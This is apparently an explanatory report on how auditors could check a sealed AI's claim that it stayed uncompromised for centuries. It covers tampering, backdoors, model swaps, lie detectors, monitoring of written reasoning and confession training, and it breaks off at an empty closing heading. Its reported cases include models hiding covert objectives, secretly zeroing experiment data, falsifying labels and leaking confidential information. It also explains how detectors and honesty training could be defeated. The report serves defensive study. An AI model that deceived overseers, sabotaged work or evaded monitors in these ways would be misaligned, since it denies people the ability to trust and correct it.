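# Verifying an Isolated AI's Claim That It Has Stayed Uncompromised for Centuries

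## What the claim says

Suppose that people sealed an artificial intelligence (AI) system inside a guarded building three hundred years ago, and their successors have kept it running there ever since. The system now claims that in all that time nobody has tampered with it, nothing has leaked in or out, and it has not changed. Can anyone outside the building confirm this? The case is a thought experiment, since no AI has run for centuries and the models anyone would now pick for such a role are a few years old at most. But people often face the same difficulty when they rely on a system they did not watch the whole time and have to use present evidence to work out what did not happen in the past.

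In this report, isolation means that information enters and leaves the system only by permitted routes. At least one route has to exist, or nobody would hear the claim. The routes might include a terminal where staff type questions and read answers, and a maintenance door through which they carry spare parts. Isolation is usually called quarantine when people impose it because they distrust the system or because the system needs protection.

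### The parties

The AI claims that it has stayed uncompromised for centuries. The custodians are the people and institutions that keep it isolated. Assuming thirty years to a generation, the present staff are roughly the tenth generation, and none of them has met anyone who was there at the start. The auditors come from outside the custody arrangement and try to check what the AI has told them.

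*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on attacks against AI models for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, lists four kinds of attacker that might want to compromise an AI system: states, insiders, terrorist organisations, and misaligned AI agents, whose training gave them goals their developers never intended. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers and insiders only moderately likely, partly because the threat of prosecution deters them.

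The sealed building probably calls for a different ranking. Its custodians are insiders, and criminal law deters them only while some legal order enforces it, which is a lot to assume over three centuries. Banerjee and Aarne also point out that senior people can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. The AI making the claim may itself be a misaligned agent.

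### What there is to alter

A present-day AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. The model is a neural network, made of simple processing nodes arranged in layers, and each weight sets the strength of a connection between two nodes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a process that repeatedly adjusts the weights, using huge numbers of examples, until the network's output improves. After training, the model passes an input, such as a question, through the layers to produce an output. Answering a question does not in itself change the weights. Nobody has written down rules that fix the answers, so anyone who can change the weights can change what the AI does, and someone reading through the billions of numbers will not see what any one of them is for.

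Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from an AI system, which adds other components. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists a system's components for investigators: the weights, the operator's standing instructions to the model, a store of documents that the system can look things up in, the logs, the software that routes requests, and the context window, which is the text the model has before it when it answers. If the isolated AI has a lasting memory of its centuries, that memory is in such a document store, or in the weights if the custodians let training continue.

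A change could be in any of these places, and the symptom often doesn't show which one. Dehghantanha and Homayoun analyze a hypothetical incident in which a financial assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. They list five plausible causes: poisoned training examples, a corrupted entry in the document store, an instruction hidden in the input, an update to the model, and a weakness in the checks on its tools.

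What auditors can find out depends on their access to the system. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) give the usual definitions in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an auditor can only give the system inputs and study its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the weights and internal activity, and retrain the model as a test. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, training data, code and earlier test results. Questioning alone can't cover every possible input, and Casper and colleagues report that it has proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the input meets a secret condition.

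White-box access is far better, but it lets the auditors examine only the system as it is today. To tell whether the system has changed, they also need a baseline, which is a trusted description or copy made at the start. Here the baseline is three hundred years old, and unless the founders lodged a copy elsewhere, the custodians have held it all that time.

### Four denials in one

The AI's statement sounds like a single claim and contains four:

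- No information passed by a hidden channel, a route that the rules of the isolation do not permit.
- Nobody tampered with the system, that is, made an unauthorised change to it.
- The system committed no sabotage, meaning covert harm to the work or records entrusted to it.
- The system did not drift: its behaviour and goals did not change gradually in a way that nobody intended.

The failure of any one of these is a compromise, and each can fail while the other three hold.

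A hidden channel can leak information from an isolated AI even if its weights and behavior stay the same and it harms nothing. For example, the machine draws more power for some computations than for others, so someone with a meter on the supply line could collect information for decades by measuring the difference.

As an example of tampering, suppose that in year 90 a technician replaces a failing disk and uses the visit to edit the weights so that the AI will answer a class of questions its makers trained it to refuse. The technician got access through a route the rules allow for such repairs. The AI does no covert damage, and the change is not drift, because the technician made it deliberately.

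An AI can commit sabotage without an outsider's involvement. For example, it could have entered false readings in the building's maintenance records since the first week without changing in any way, so its weights would still match the baseline exactly. Current models have done similar things on a small scale. Anthropic, an AI developer, describes a test in which a model replaced the working numbers in an experiment with zeros and let the run pass as a success.

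The AI can drift even if nobody edits it, nothing breaches its isolation, and it conceals nothing. Suppose it stores notes on its past answers and consults them when a similar question comes up. Small biases in the early notes influence later ones, and after two centuries its advice on a subject such as rationing water is very different from the advice it first gave.

The four parts of the claim are logically separate but probably not independent in practice. A hidden channel gives someone a way to tamper with the system, and they may tamper with it to make it commit sabotage. The chance that the whole claim is true depends on how often such failures occur together. If auditors give each part a 5% chance of having failed, and the failures always occur together, the whole claim has a 95% chance of being true. That is the maximum, because the whole claim can't be more likely than its least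 likely part. The chance falls to 80% if no two failures ever occur together, and to about 81% (0.95⁴) if the failures are independent.

Banerjee and Aarne define AI integrity as ensuring that systems are "free from secret or unauthorized modifications that could compromise their outputs or behavior". They take the term from information security, where integrity is grouped with confidentiality (secrets stay secret) and availability (the system works when people need it). The meter on the supply line is a failure of confidentiality but not of integrity, so the AI's claim covers more than integrity. It doesn't cover availability, because it could be true even if the machine had been switched off for a century.

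Integrity has much the same meaning here. A system has integrity if it is free of secret or unauthorised changes that affect what it does. Drift counts as a loss of integrity because nobody authorised the change. Sabotage is harder to classify because the weights may be intact. In that case, the work and the records have lost their integrity, a term that information security has always applied to data as well as to machines.

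In this report, "sabotage" on its own refers only to what the system does itself. Banerjee and Aarne use "model sabotage" for attacks that degrade a model, making it less capable or more wasteful of computing power. They contrast it with "model subversion", in which the attacker builds a malicious behaviour into the model so that it serves the attacker. Subversion ranges from a political slant, through backdoors, to what they call secret loyalties, where the model schemes on the attacker's behalf without needing a trigger. (They think present models lack the capability for secret loyalties.) This report counts both model sabotage and model subversion as tampering, because both are things that somebody does to a model.

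The AI's statement looks especially odd under one attack on the list, a model swap, in which the attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the legitimate model's weights with the poisoned ones. The claim that nobody has altered the AI might then be true of the replacement, but the replacement is not the legitimate model.

### A claim about every moment

All this is a denial that something ever happened, and computer scientists have an exact account of claims with that form. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat the run of a program as an endless sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences, namely those that have the property. Some properties amount to saying that a certain bad thing does not happen. The technical name is "safety property", which has nothing to do with AI safety in particular. Write σ for a run, σᵢ for its first *i* states,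 and β for any way in which a run might continue. Then P is a safety property if, for every run σ,

σ ∉ P ⟹ ∃*i* ∀β : σᵢβ ∉ P

This means that if a run lacks the property, something bad happened at an identifiable point in it, and no continuation from that point can restore the property.

A single act of tampering makes the claim "Nobody has tampered with the system" false, and nothing done later can make it true again. If a technician alters the weights in year 90 and restores the originals in year 91, every number matches the baseline again, but the claim is still false. Even a perfect comparison of today's system with a perfect baseline, which is about the best result anyone could get from examining the machine, would show only that the two match, not whether the system was ever changed. What the altered AI told people during that year may have mattered a good deal.

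The form of the claim also makes the evidence lopsided. One authentic trace of a single exception refutes the claim, whereas a clean inspection supports it only for the day of the inspection. Over 300 years, custodians who examine the system for one full day each year see 300 of nearly 110,000 days, or about 0.3%. How much confidence a long run of clean inspections should justify is a statistical question that depends on how likely each inspection was to catch a breach. Nobody has the complete sequence of states in which Alpern and Schneider's "identifiable point" exists, so auditors work from logs.

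Alpern and Schneider contrast safety properties with liveness properties, which require that some good thing eventually happens, such as a program finishing. Unlike a safety property, a simple liveness property like this one can be confirmed by a single observation, but no finite record can refute it, because the good thing may still happen. If the AI had claimed only that an outside inspector once opened the case and found the weights in order, one genuine record of the visit would confirm it.

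Drift fits the scheme less well than tampering does. Alpern and Schneider require the bad thing to be discrete, but a gradual change doesn't occur at a definite moment unless somebody sets a limit. The founders might have written a thousand test questions and ruled that the system has drifted once more than fifty of its answers differ from the baseline. The bad thing is then the first time the system exceeds that limit. If the founders specified neither the questions nor the limit, the auditors have to choose both afterwards, and their choices may well determine whether the claim counts as true.

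### Unchanged, sound, trustworthy

The claim covers only the time since isolation began, so it leaves out a major possibility, that the system was already compromised. Banerjee and Aarne think the main way to attack a model is to poison its training data. If the model finished training before it was isolated, any such attack would have happened before the period the claim covers. Bengio and colleagues define tampering in their glossary as secret interference with a system's *development*. A backdoor inserted then would remain in the weights for all three centuries, while the AI truthfully stated that nobody had touched it since isolation began. Comparing the system with its baseline would not reveal the backdoor, because the baseline would contain it too.

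A system can also be dangerous without an attacker. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, and ordinary training can produce it by accident. An AI that has had the same bad goals from the start is intact by Banerjee and Aarne's definition.

Another work with the same main title, *AI Integrity: A New Paradigm for Verifiable AI Governance* (2026), defines integrity by how a system chooses among values. The choice must be consistent and open to outside scrutiny, whichever values the system holds, and measurement, not the system's own account, must establish this. An AI that has hidden its aims since its first day lacks integrity under this definition, though it has integrity in Banerjee and Aarne's sense. An AI that openly and consistently applies a repellent set of values has integrity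 under both definitions.

If the claim were confirmed, whatever the founders knew about the system would still apply. People today could rely on the founders' tests if those tests were thorough and gave good reason to trust the system. But proof that the system has not changed would hardly be reassuring if the founders quarantined it because it frightened them.

### What stands in for the missing case

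There is no sealed AI three hundred years old to examine, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, and none of it fits exactly. Institutions have guarded dangerous materials and important records for decades, which gives some idea of how custody fails when staff and governments change, but nothing they guarded could answer questions about itself. Results from cryptography and statistics apply whatever is being guarded, but only as long as their assumptions hold, and an assumption such as the secrecy of a key may not hold for three hundred years.

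The closest evidence comes from experiments on present models, in which researchers plant a known flaw and see whether auditors find it. Unlike in the sealed building, someone knows the right answer. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic and had a person working with an automated auditing agent look for them. The pair identified all three and did not accuse either of the two harmless models. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal their sabotage, and an AI that has kept a secret for three hundred years would presumably be better at hiding it.

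## What the AI's own assurance is worth as evidence

The auditors' cheapest test is to ask the AI, and they already have the result, because the claim they are checking is what the AI says when anyone asks. A short argument suggests that they should learn almost nothing from it:

1. Evidence supports a hypothesis only if it is more probable under that hypothesis than under its rivals.
2. A compromised AI would usually give the same assurance as an intact one.
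3. So the assurance should barely change anyone's estimate of whether the AI is compromised.

Few people would dispute the first premise, which follows from probability theory. The premise about compromised AIs is a claim about how actual systems behave, and some experiments count against it.

### Starting from a 10% suspicion

Suppose the auditors think, before asking, that there is a 10% chance that the AI is compromised. An intact AI would give the assurance with probability 0.99 (it might garble the answer or decline to commit itself), and a compromised AI would give it with probability 0.95. Write C for "compromised", I for "intact" and A for "the AI gives its assurance". P(A | C) means the probability of A given C. Bayes' rule then gives the chance of compromise after the auditors have heard the assurance:

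P(C | A) = P(A | C) P(C) / [P(A | C) P(C) + P(A | I) P(I)]

= (0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.90)

= 0.095 / 0.986 ≈ 0.096

The chance of compromise falls from 10% to about 9.6%.

The same calculation is easier with a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the system is intact than if it is compromised. Here it is 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04. The auditors started with odds of 9 to 1 that the AI was intact, and multiplying by the ratio gives about 9.4 to 1. A ratio of exactly 1 would leave the odds unchanged. The ratio doesn't depend on the starting estimate, so auditors who disagree about how suspicious to be can still agree about what the assurance is worth. An auditor who starts out 50% confident that the AI is intact ends at about 51%.

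The AI has presumably given every generation of custodians the same assurance, but the repetitions add almost nothing to the first. Whatever makes a compromised AI deny the compromise on Monday will very likely make it do so on Tuesday, so the assurances aren't independent evidence. If they were, a hundred of them, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.04, would raise the odds that the AI is uncompromised from 9 to 1 to more than 450 to 1.

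### When lying costs nothing

Economists have a related result about what a speaker's interests do to a message. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows something and a receiver who acts on what the sender tells them. Any message costs the sender the same, true or false, and the receiver can't check it. (The usual name for this is "cheap talk".)

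In their best-known example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to the number, and the sender wants the action to be higher than the number by a fixed amount *b*. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the action taken and the one it wants. Exact reporting can't last, because the sender would exaggerate if the receiver took the reports at face value. Vaguer messages that only place the number in one of several ranges can last. The further apart the two sides' interests are, the fewer ranges there can be. With *b* at 0.05 there can be three at most, and once *b* reaches 0.25 the messages carry no information.

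In the sealed building, an intact AI and a compromised one would probably both want the auditors to judge them intact. If a statement reliably persuaded the auditors, a compromised AI would make it too, and the statement would stop being good evidence. There could be exceptions, such as an AI that objects to a hidden channel somebody has built into it and wants the auditors to find it. Its word would be worth more because it would want the same thing as the auditors.

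Crawford and Sobel also assume that the sender chooses its message to get what it wants. A current language model may instead produce the answer that its training made most likely, whether or not that answer serves any goal. Researchers therefore need to test whether compromised models actually deny being compromised.

### Some models always deny it

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, gave the OpenAI model GPT-4.1 ordinary jobs with a hidden objective attached. In one, it arranged travel for conference visitors but had to book only American Airlines, however expensive the flights. In another, it planned a day trip while sharing the user's location indefinitely with an outside email address. They told it to keep the objective confidential. When they later asked the model directly whether it had a hidden objective, it never admitted to one. For that model and that question,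 the probability of a denial given compromise was 1, which is worse for the auditors than the 0.95 in the example.

Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, revealed more in the same kind of test, disclosing up to 40% of the details of its hidden objectives without any special technique. So the 0.95 varies a good deal from model to model, and anyone applying the argument to the sealed AI has to guess the figure for that AI.

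Newer models' assurances are not fully reliable either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. This was rare, but when Apollo asked follow-up questions, the model sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or withheld a correction.

### Reading the lie instead of the words

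The auditors could better judge the AI's assurance if something besides its words showed whether it was lying. But researchers in this field usually define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false, so no lie detector will catch an AI that is sincerely mistaken about its own past.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) report probably the most careful test of such detectors so far, carried out for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. They distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The "weak hope" is that detectors will be one useful tool among several, which requires only a moderate signal, even one that responds to misbehaviour in general. The "strong hope" is that detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, for instance that there is at least a 95% probability that it does not believe it has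 a certain goal. Auditors who want to rely on the sealed AI's denial need something like the strong hope to hold.

Testing a lie detector requires known lies, which are hard to get. A model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. The training may have changed its belief, or taught it to repeat the sentence automatically. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of earlier test models, including the AuditBench models that researchers trained not to confess, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

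The researchers therefore trained 13 models, starting from two versions of the Qwen model. Some of these models believe that the user is female. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, such a model uses the feminine forms, but when the user asks whether it knows their gender, it says that it has no information. Others underperform on purpose in mathematics when the questions are in English. Each model states the belief in its chain of thought, the reasoning written out before the answer, and then denies it in the answer. For the gender and mathematics models, the researchers also checked that the belief affected tasks unlike those in training. For comparison, they told 31 unmodified models to lie about trivia questions that the models could answer correctly.

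The researchers tried four detectors. One was a second AI model that read the whole transcript, including the chain of thought, and judged whether the answer was a lie. Two were probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations, the numbers passing through its layers as it works. One of these probes read the activations as the model answered "did you lie in the last message?" For the last detector, the researchers asked the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the suspect answer and looked at the probabilities it gave "yes" and "no" each time.

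The researchers scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing scores 0.5. When models lied on instruction, all four detectors did better on more capable models. The two probes and the unrelated questions had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85 on Qwen models lying on instruction, but only between 0.50 and 0.65 on the models trained to lie. The "did you lie?" probe did best on the trained models, at 0.65. It had scored 0.85 on models that received the gender secret only as an instruction, so the training seems to have lowered its score. This is a problem for auditors because tampering with an AI's weights is much more like training it than like giving it an instruction.

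The judge that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but the selection of transcripts favored it. To make sure that the models really held their hidden beliefs, Cooney and colleagues discarded transcripts in which the belief did not appear in the written reasoning. They conclude that the strong hope is far out of reach for current methods but that the weak hope remains plausible.

### What an imperfect detector does to the 10%

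Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that every compromised AI knows about the compromise and denies it. The auditors run a detector on the denial. If the detector is right 65% of the time about liars and about honest speakers alike, and it raises no alarm, the chance of compromise falls from 10% to about 5.6%:

(0.35 × 0.10) / (0.35 × 0.10 + 0.65 × 0.90) = 0.035 / 0.62 ≈ 0.056

With 82% in both directions it falls to about 2.4%. Either result beats the bare assurance by a long way.

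Equal accuracy in both directions is a simplification, though. Cooney and colleagues set the two probes and the unrelated-questions detector to raise an alarm on only about 1% of ordinary text. If a detector also flagged just 1% of honest denials, a balanced accuracy of 0.65 would mean that it caught only 31% of the lies. Silence from such a detector means much less, and an alarm means much more:

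| Detector | Lies caught | Honest answers passed | Chance of compromise if no alarm | Chance of compromise if alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 both ways | 65% | 65% | 5.6% | 17% |
| 0.82 both ways | 82% | 82% | 2.4% | 34% |
| 0.65 on average, few false alarms | 31% | 99% | 7.2% | 78% |

The 2.4% chance of compromise appears to meet the strong hope's 95% standard comfortably, but mostly because the auditors were already 90% sure that the AI was intact before they used the detector. Auditors who started at even odds would end up only 82% sure. To reach 95%, they would need a detector that is right 95% of the time for both intact and compromised AIs, and some reason to think that accuracy measured on today's models holds for a system three hundred years old. Cooney and colleagues also did not train any model to beat their detectors, which someone tampering with the sealed AI might well do.

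### Would more access help?

One response is to give the auditors more to examine. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much this helps. They trained small neural networks to detect lies by four language models, varying how far into the model the detector could see, how many queries it had to learn from, and how large it was. The crucial step was letting the detector see one layer of internal activity in addition to the text and word probabilities. More queries and a larger detector helped modestly. When the detector had not been trained on the kind of lie being told, deeper access did not always improve the result, but a larger detector still helped. Any lies the sealed AI tells would presumably be of an unfamiliar kind.

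A more hopeful result comes from adapting the concealed information test, in which a police examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, gave models questions with several possible answers and used their activations to detect which answer they recognised as correct. Across eight models that he had told to answer falsely, the method found the hidden answer with a balanced accuracy between 0.70 and 0.87, compared with 0.25 for chance. On questions that the models couldn't answer, it scored between 0.28 and 0.40. It also worked on a model that he had trained to give wrong answers unless a trigger appeared.

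An auditor could try something similar on the sealed AI by listing ten years and checking whether it reacts to one of them as the year when someone altered its weights. This is unlikely to work, because Dingeto's tests concern exam and trivia questions, not events in a model's own history. His method also needs a copy of the model from before the modification, here the custodians' baseline, to flag when a model's answer differs from the one it recognises. Dingeto acknowledges that a model trained to obscure its recognition can defeat the method.

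### Written reasoning is becoming less revealing

The detector that did best in the UK study relies on the model writing down what it is doing, which OpenAI has reported is becoming less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to write down anything incriminating and has more control over what it writes.

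OpenAI tested how well models can control their written reasoning by giving them a problem and an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. Among chains of thought of similar length, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, and still gave the right answer.

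Some of the decline appears even when nobody asks the model to hide anything. OpenAI attributes most of this to Astra's shorter chains of thought, which often omit the evidence a monitor needs. The evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which it was told to do so. OpenAI reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI has also seen no sign that Astra can hide reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so the risk may be confined to tasks that need little written reasoning.

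Unfortunately, a false denial is probably such a task. "No, nobody has altered me" takes so little thought that a model can produce it without writing down any intermediate steps. In one set of sabotage tests, a monitor tuned to catch as much as possible missed almost nothing, but it could see Astra's actions as well as its reasoning. An auditor who has only a denial to examine has no actions to check.

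### Models that own up

So far the argument has taken the AI's dishonesty as given. Developers can also try to make a compromised AI unlikely to deny the compromise. If they succeed, an AI's denial becomes good evidence that it has not been compromised.

Li and colleagues did this with 385 school-level questions. They made two short dialogues from each, one in which the model answers correctly and one in which it answers wrongly. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. They trained GPT-4.1 on these 770 examples, which contain nothing about hidden objectives, and then repeated the airline and day-trip tests along with two others. The model that had never confessed now confessed almost every time, even though its instructions still told it to keep the secret. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives admitted with the share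 of admissions that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98. When it had no hidden objective, it claimed to have one in at most 1% of cases.

Those figures imply that the model admitted to roughly 97% of its hidden objectives and denied 3%. If the same rates held for the sealed AI, a denial would take the chance of compromise from 10% to about 0.3%:

(0.03 × 0.10) / (0.03 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.90) = 0.003 / 0.894 ≈ 0.003

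The likelihood ratio would rise from 1.04 to 33. This is the best case anyone can currently make for trusting an AI's own assurance.

A second approach is to train an AI to report its own misbehaviour without being asked. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, published on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained AI agents to call a reporting tool when they covertly misbehave. They reasoned that models have a strong tendency to continue familiar patterns, so a report that always follows misbehaviour in training should become hard to suppress, whatever the model's goals are. They then tested the agents in 15 new environments, with instructions to carry out a hidden task alongside the real one. The rate of successful, undetected attacks fell from 56% to 6% for GPT-4.1 and from 41% to 9% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, with almost no false reports. The agents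 also reported misbehaviour that nobody had told them to commit. One forwarded confidential information to a competitor on its own initiative and filed a report on itself while doing so.

Models sometimes confess without any such training if someone asks the right question. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes the Anthropic test in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, working on a simulated research project it had objected to, replaced an experiment's working numbers with zeros. After the run, it considered mentioning the zeros but decided not to, and wrote a summary reporting no errors. The simulated project lead then asked whether the run had used the approved settings and whether the summary had left out any local changes. The model admitted everything, and later explained that the questions had "left me no room to lie by omission".

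In 20 runs of that scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered covertly in 11 and openly in 8. Ten of the other eleven models tested never interfered covertly. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that produce this behaviour, and the model often suspected a test, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. The transcript is also a single example, and Astra did the opposite under Apollo's follow-up questions. It still suggests an easy improvement for the auditors, which is to ask specific questions. The sealed AI's claim is a general assurance, much like the summary of the run. A question such as "Who opened the case between year 89 and year 92, and what did they change?" leaves less room for omission, and a false answer to it would have to be an outright lie.

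### What the compromise does to the training

Trained honesty is hard to rely on because the compromise may have removed it. In the experiments by Li and Lee and their colleagues, nothing altered the weights after the confession training. The misbehaviour came from an instruction or from the situation, so the habit of admitting misbehaviour was still in place. A technician who edits the sealed AI's weights in year 90 can also edit that habit, and has good reason to do so.

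Making an AI's self-reports unreliable may not even take much intent. Li and colleagues trained a model to give occasional false answers without training it to admit them. Although nothing in this training taught the model to deny anything, its accuracy at saying whether its last answer was true fell from 99% to 72%, where guessing would score 50%. Lee and colleagues found a weakness that requires no change to the weights. They used another model to search for instructions that would defeat agents' habit of reporting a hidden task, and found that describing the task as routine compliance work made the agents report it less often.

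The 97% is therefore the rate at which a compromised AI admits it if the compromise has left its training intact. Suppose that some compromises remove the training, and that the AI then denies being compromised with probability 0.95, as in the original example. If a tenth of compromises remove the training, a denial lowers the auditors' probability of compromise from 10% to about 1.4%. If half do, it falls to 5.2%, and if nine tenths do, to 8.8%, which is close to where the bare assurance left it.

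The disagreement is mainly about that share, which probably differs between the parts of the claim. Someone who reads the power supply with a meter doesn't affect the AI's honesty, although the AI may never have noticed and so have nothing to confess. Drift could wear away its honesty along with everything else. The denial is worth least when a competent person who knows about the training has deliberately tampered with the AI, which is also the case that worries the auditors most.

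Verifiers could test whether the AI still admits its mistakes by asking it hard questions until it gets some wrong, then asking it whether those answers were true. Failing the test would be evidence that it no longer does, but passing would show only that it admits mistakes about subjects such as chemistry or geography. An attacker could install a backdoor that stops the AI from admitting mistakes only when the question concerns its own history, and it would still pass every time.

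### Why an admission is worth more than a denial

Suppose the AI is asked again and says it has been compromised. In the original example, an intact AI fails to give the assurance 1% of the time and a compromised one 5% of the time. If every such failure is an admission, an admission raises the chance of compromise from 10% to about 36%, whereas the assurance lowered it by less than half a percentage point.

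An admission is also harder for an attacker to undermine than a denial. A denial is good evidence only if compromised AIs nearly always confess, whereas an admission is good evidence if intact AIs hardly ever do. Whoever compromises the system can stop it from confessing but has no influence over what an intact AI says. With the confession training in place, an admission raises the probability of compromise from 10% to about 92%. If half of all compromises remove the training, the probability is still 85%, and if nine tenths do, it is 61%. Researchers can also measure how often intact models make false admissions by questioning models they know to be intact, as Li and colleagues did with the models that had no hidden objective, but they can't measure how often the sealed AI would confess after an attack of unknown design.

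An AI could still falsely admit to being compromised. A leading question might prompt a false admission, or an intact AI might make one because it wants its quarantine to end. An enemy of the custodians might also plant an admission to discredit them, but if the enemy altered the system to produce it, the AI has been compromised and the admission is true.

An admission also gives auditors details to check, which a denial does not. Li and colleagues recovered between 28% and 100% of the details of a hidden objective by asking a multiple-choice question first and then open ones. If the sealed AI says that a technician edited its weights in year 90 while replacing a disk, the auditors can look for the visit in the maintenance records and for the edit in the weights.

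## Whether the AI could know that it is uncompromised

An AI can sincerely deny that it has been compromised and be wrong. Even if the auditors were certain that the sealed AI believed its claim, they would still have to ask what it based that belief on. It might have relied on its memories of the centuries, its logs, or an inspection of its own workings that found nothing wrong.

An AI with perfect memory and self-knowledge would still miss a meter on its power supply line, so the most it can honestly report about hidden channels of that kind is that it knows of none. It has a better chance of noticing tampering or drift, which change the system itself. It should know about any sabotage it has committed, provided that nobody has altered its memory.

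### Remembering happens now

Russell (1921) observed in *The Analysis of Mind* that everything that makes up a memory happens in the present, whatever time the memory is about. It is therefore logically possible to remember an event that never happened. His extreme example was a world that came into existence five minutes ago, with people who remember an unreal past.

Russell used this example to show what remembering consists of, not as a serious hypothesis. It shows that no present memory guarantees a past event, but not that memories are probably false, so it is not by itself a reason to disbelieve the AI.

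But false memories are a more realistic worry for the AI than for Russell's population. A technician with access to the disks could rewrite its document store in an afternoon. An attacker could also replace the model and leave the old document store connected. A day after being installed, the new model would "remember" three hundred years in the building.

The auditors have one advantage over anyone in Russell's world, where the false memories and all the evidence appeared together and are consistent with each other. A technician who edits the AI's memory leaves the rest of the world as it was, so outside records may contradict the edited memory. For example, a supplier's files might still contain the delivery note for the disk that the technician fitted in year 90.

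### Several copies of the same newspaper

The AI might answer that it has checked its memory against its logs. Ludwig Wittgenstein considered a similar check in section 265 of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A man is unsure whether he has remembered a train's departure time correctly, so he pictures the page of the timetable. Hauptli's *Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* explains the objection that justification means appealing to something independent, so a mental picture that nobody can test for correctness can't confirm the first memory. Wittgenstein compares the man to someone who buys several copies of the same newspaper to make sure that its report is true.

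Logs that the AI writes itself, or keeps on the same disks as its memory, cannot independently confirm that memory. A technician could delete the year-90 visit from both, and they would still agree. If the AI compiled the log from a memory that was already false, the two would agree without anyone altering the log.

Comparing two stored copies of the AI's memory can expose damage from a failing disk, because a random fault is unlikely to damage both in the same place, but it can't expose tampering by someone who makes the same change to both.

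Wittgenstein was also discussing a table that exists only in the imagination, where nobody else can consult it. But the custodians can give a copy of a log to someone else, and as long as the AI and its technicians can't reach that copy, it is independent in the sense Wittgenstein required.

### A gauge that agrees with itself

The AI's best argument from its own experience is probably its track record:

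1. In year 1 my self-check found me intact, and I was intact.
2. The same happened in year 2, and in every year since.
3. So my self-check is reliable.
4. Today it finds me intact.
5. So I am probably intact.

The problem is the second half of the first premise. The AI knows that it was intact in year 1 only because the self-check found it intact and the AI remembers the result. The argument is not circular in the crudest sense, because its conclusion is not also a premise.

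Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, analysed arguments of this form, using sense perception as his main example. An argument is epistemically circular when a person can accept its premises only by relying, at least in practice, on the source that it is meant to vindicate. For example, if someone reports a goldfinch outside the kitchen window and you want to count the report as a success for eyesight, you have to look out of the window or at a photograph, and either way you are relying on eyesight.

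Jonathan Vogel's example (2000) of a car's fuel gauge, which Titelbaum goes through step by step in *Tell Me You Love Me*, makes the fault easier to see. Roxanne's gauge works, but she has never checked that it does. She sees that it reads "full", believes that the tank is full, and concludes that the gauge was right this time. After many such readings, she infers that the gauge is always right and therefore reliable. Vogel's target was reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Under that theory, each of Roxanne's steps is justified, yet she has plainly not tested the gauge.

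Stewart Cohen (2002) argued that the difficulty arises for any theory, not only reliabilism, that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know the source is reliable. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* discusses his example of a table that looks red. If someone can know that the table is red just by looking, it seems to follow that they also know it isn't a white table under red lights, although they have done nothing to rule out the lights. The sealed AI can reason in the same way that, because its log shows no visit in year 90, there was no visit, and therefore nobody has deleted a record of one.

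Titelbaum's diagnosis is the most useful one for auditors. He argues that if an investigation can't undermine a conclusion, it can't support it either. In his story, the King of England orders a jester who is rumoured to be a ladies' man to describe his conquests truthfully if he has had any, and to invent convincing ones if he hasn't. The King is equally likely to hear such tales whether or not the rumour is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and he learns nothing about the rumour, even if every tale is true.

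The auditors should ask the AI what would have made its self-check fail. If no plausible tampering would have, then passing the check three hundred times is not evidence that the AI is uncompromised.

### Everyone has to trust something

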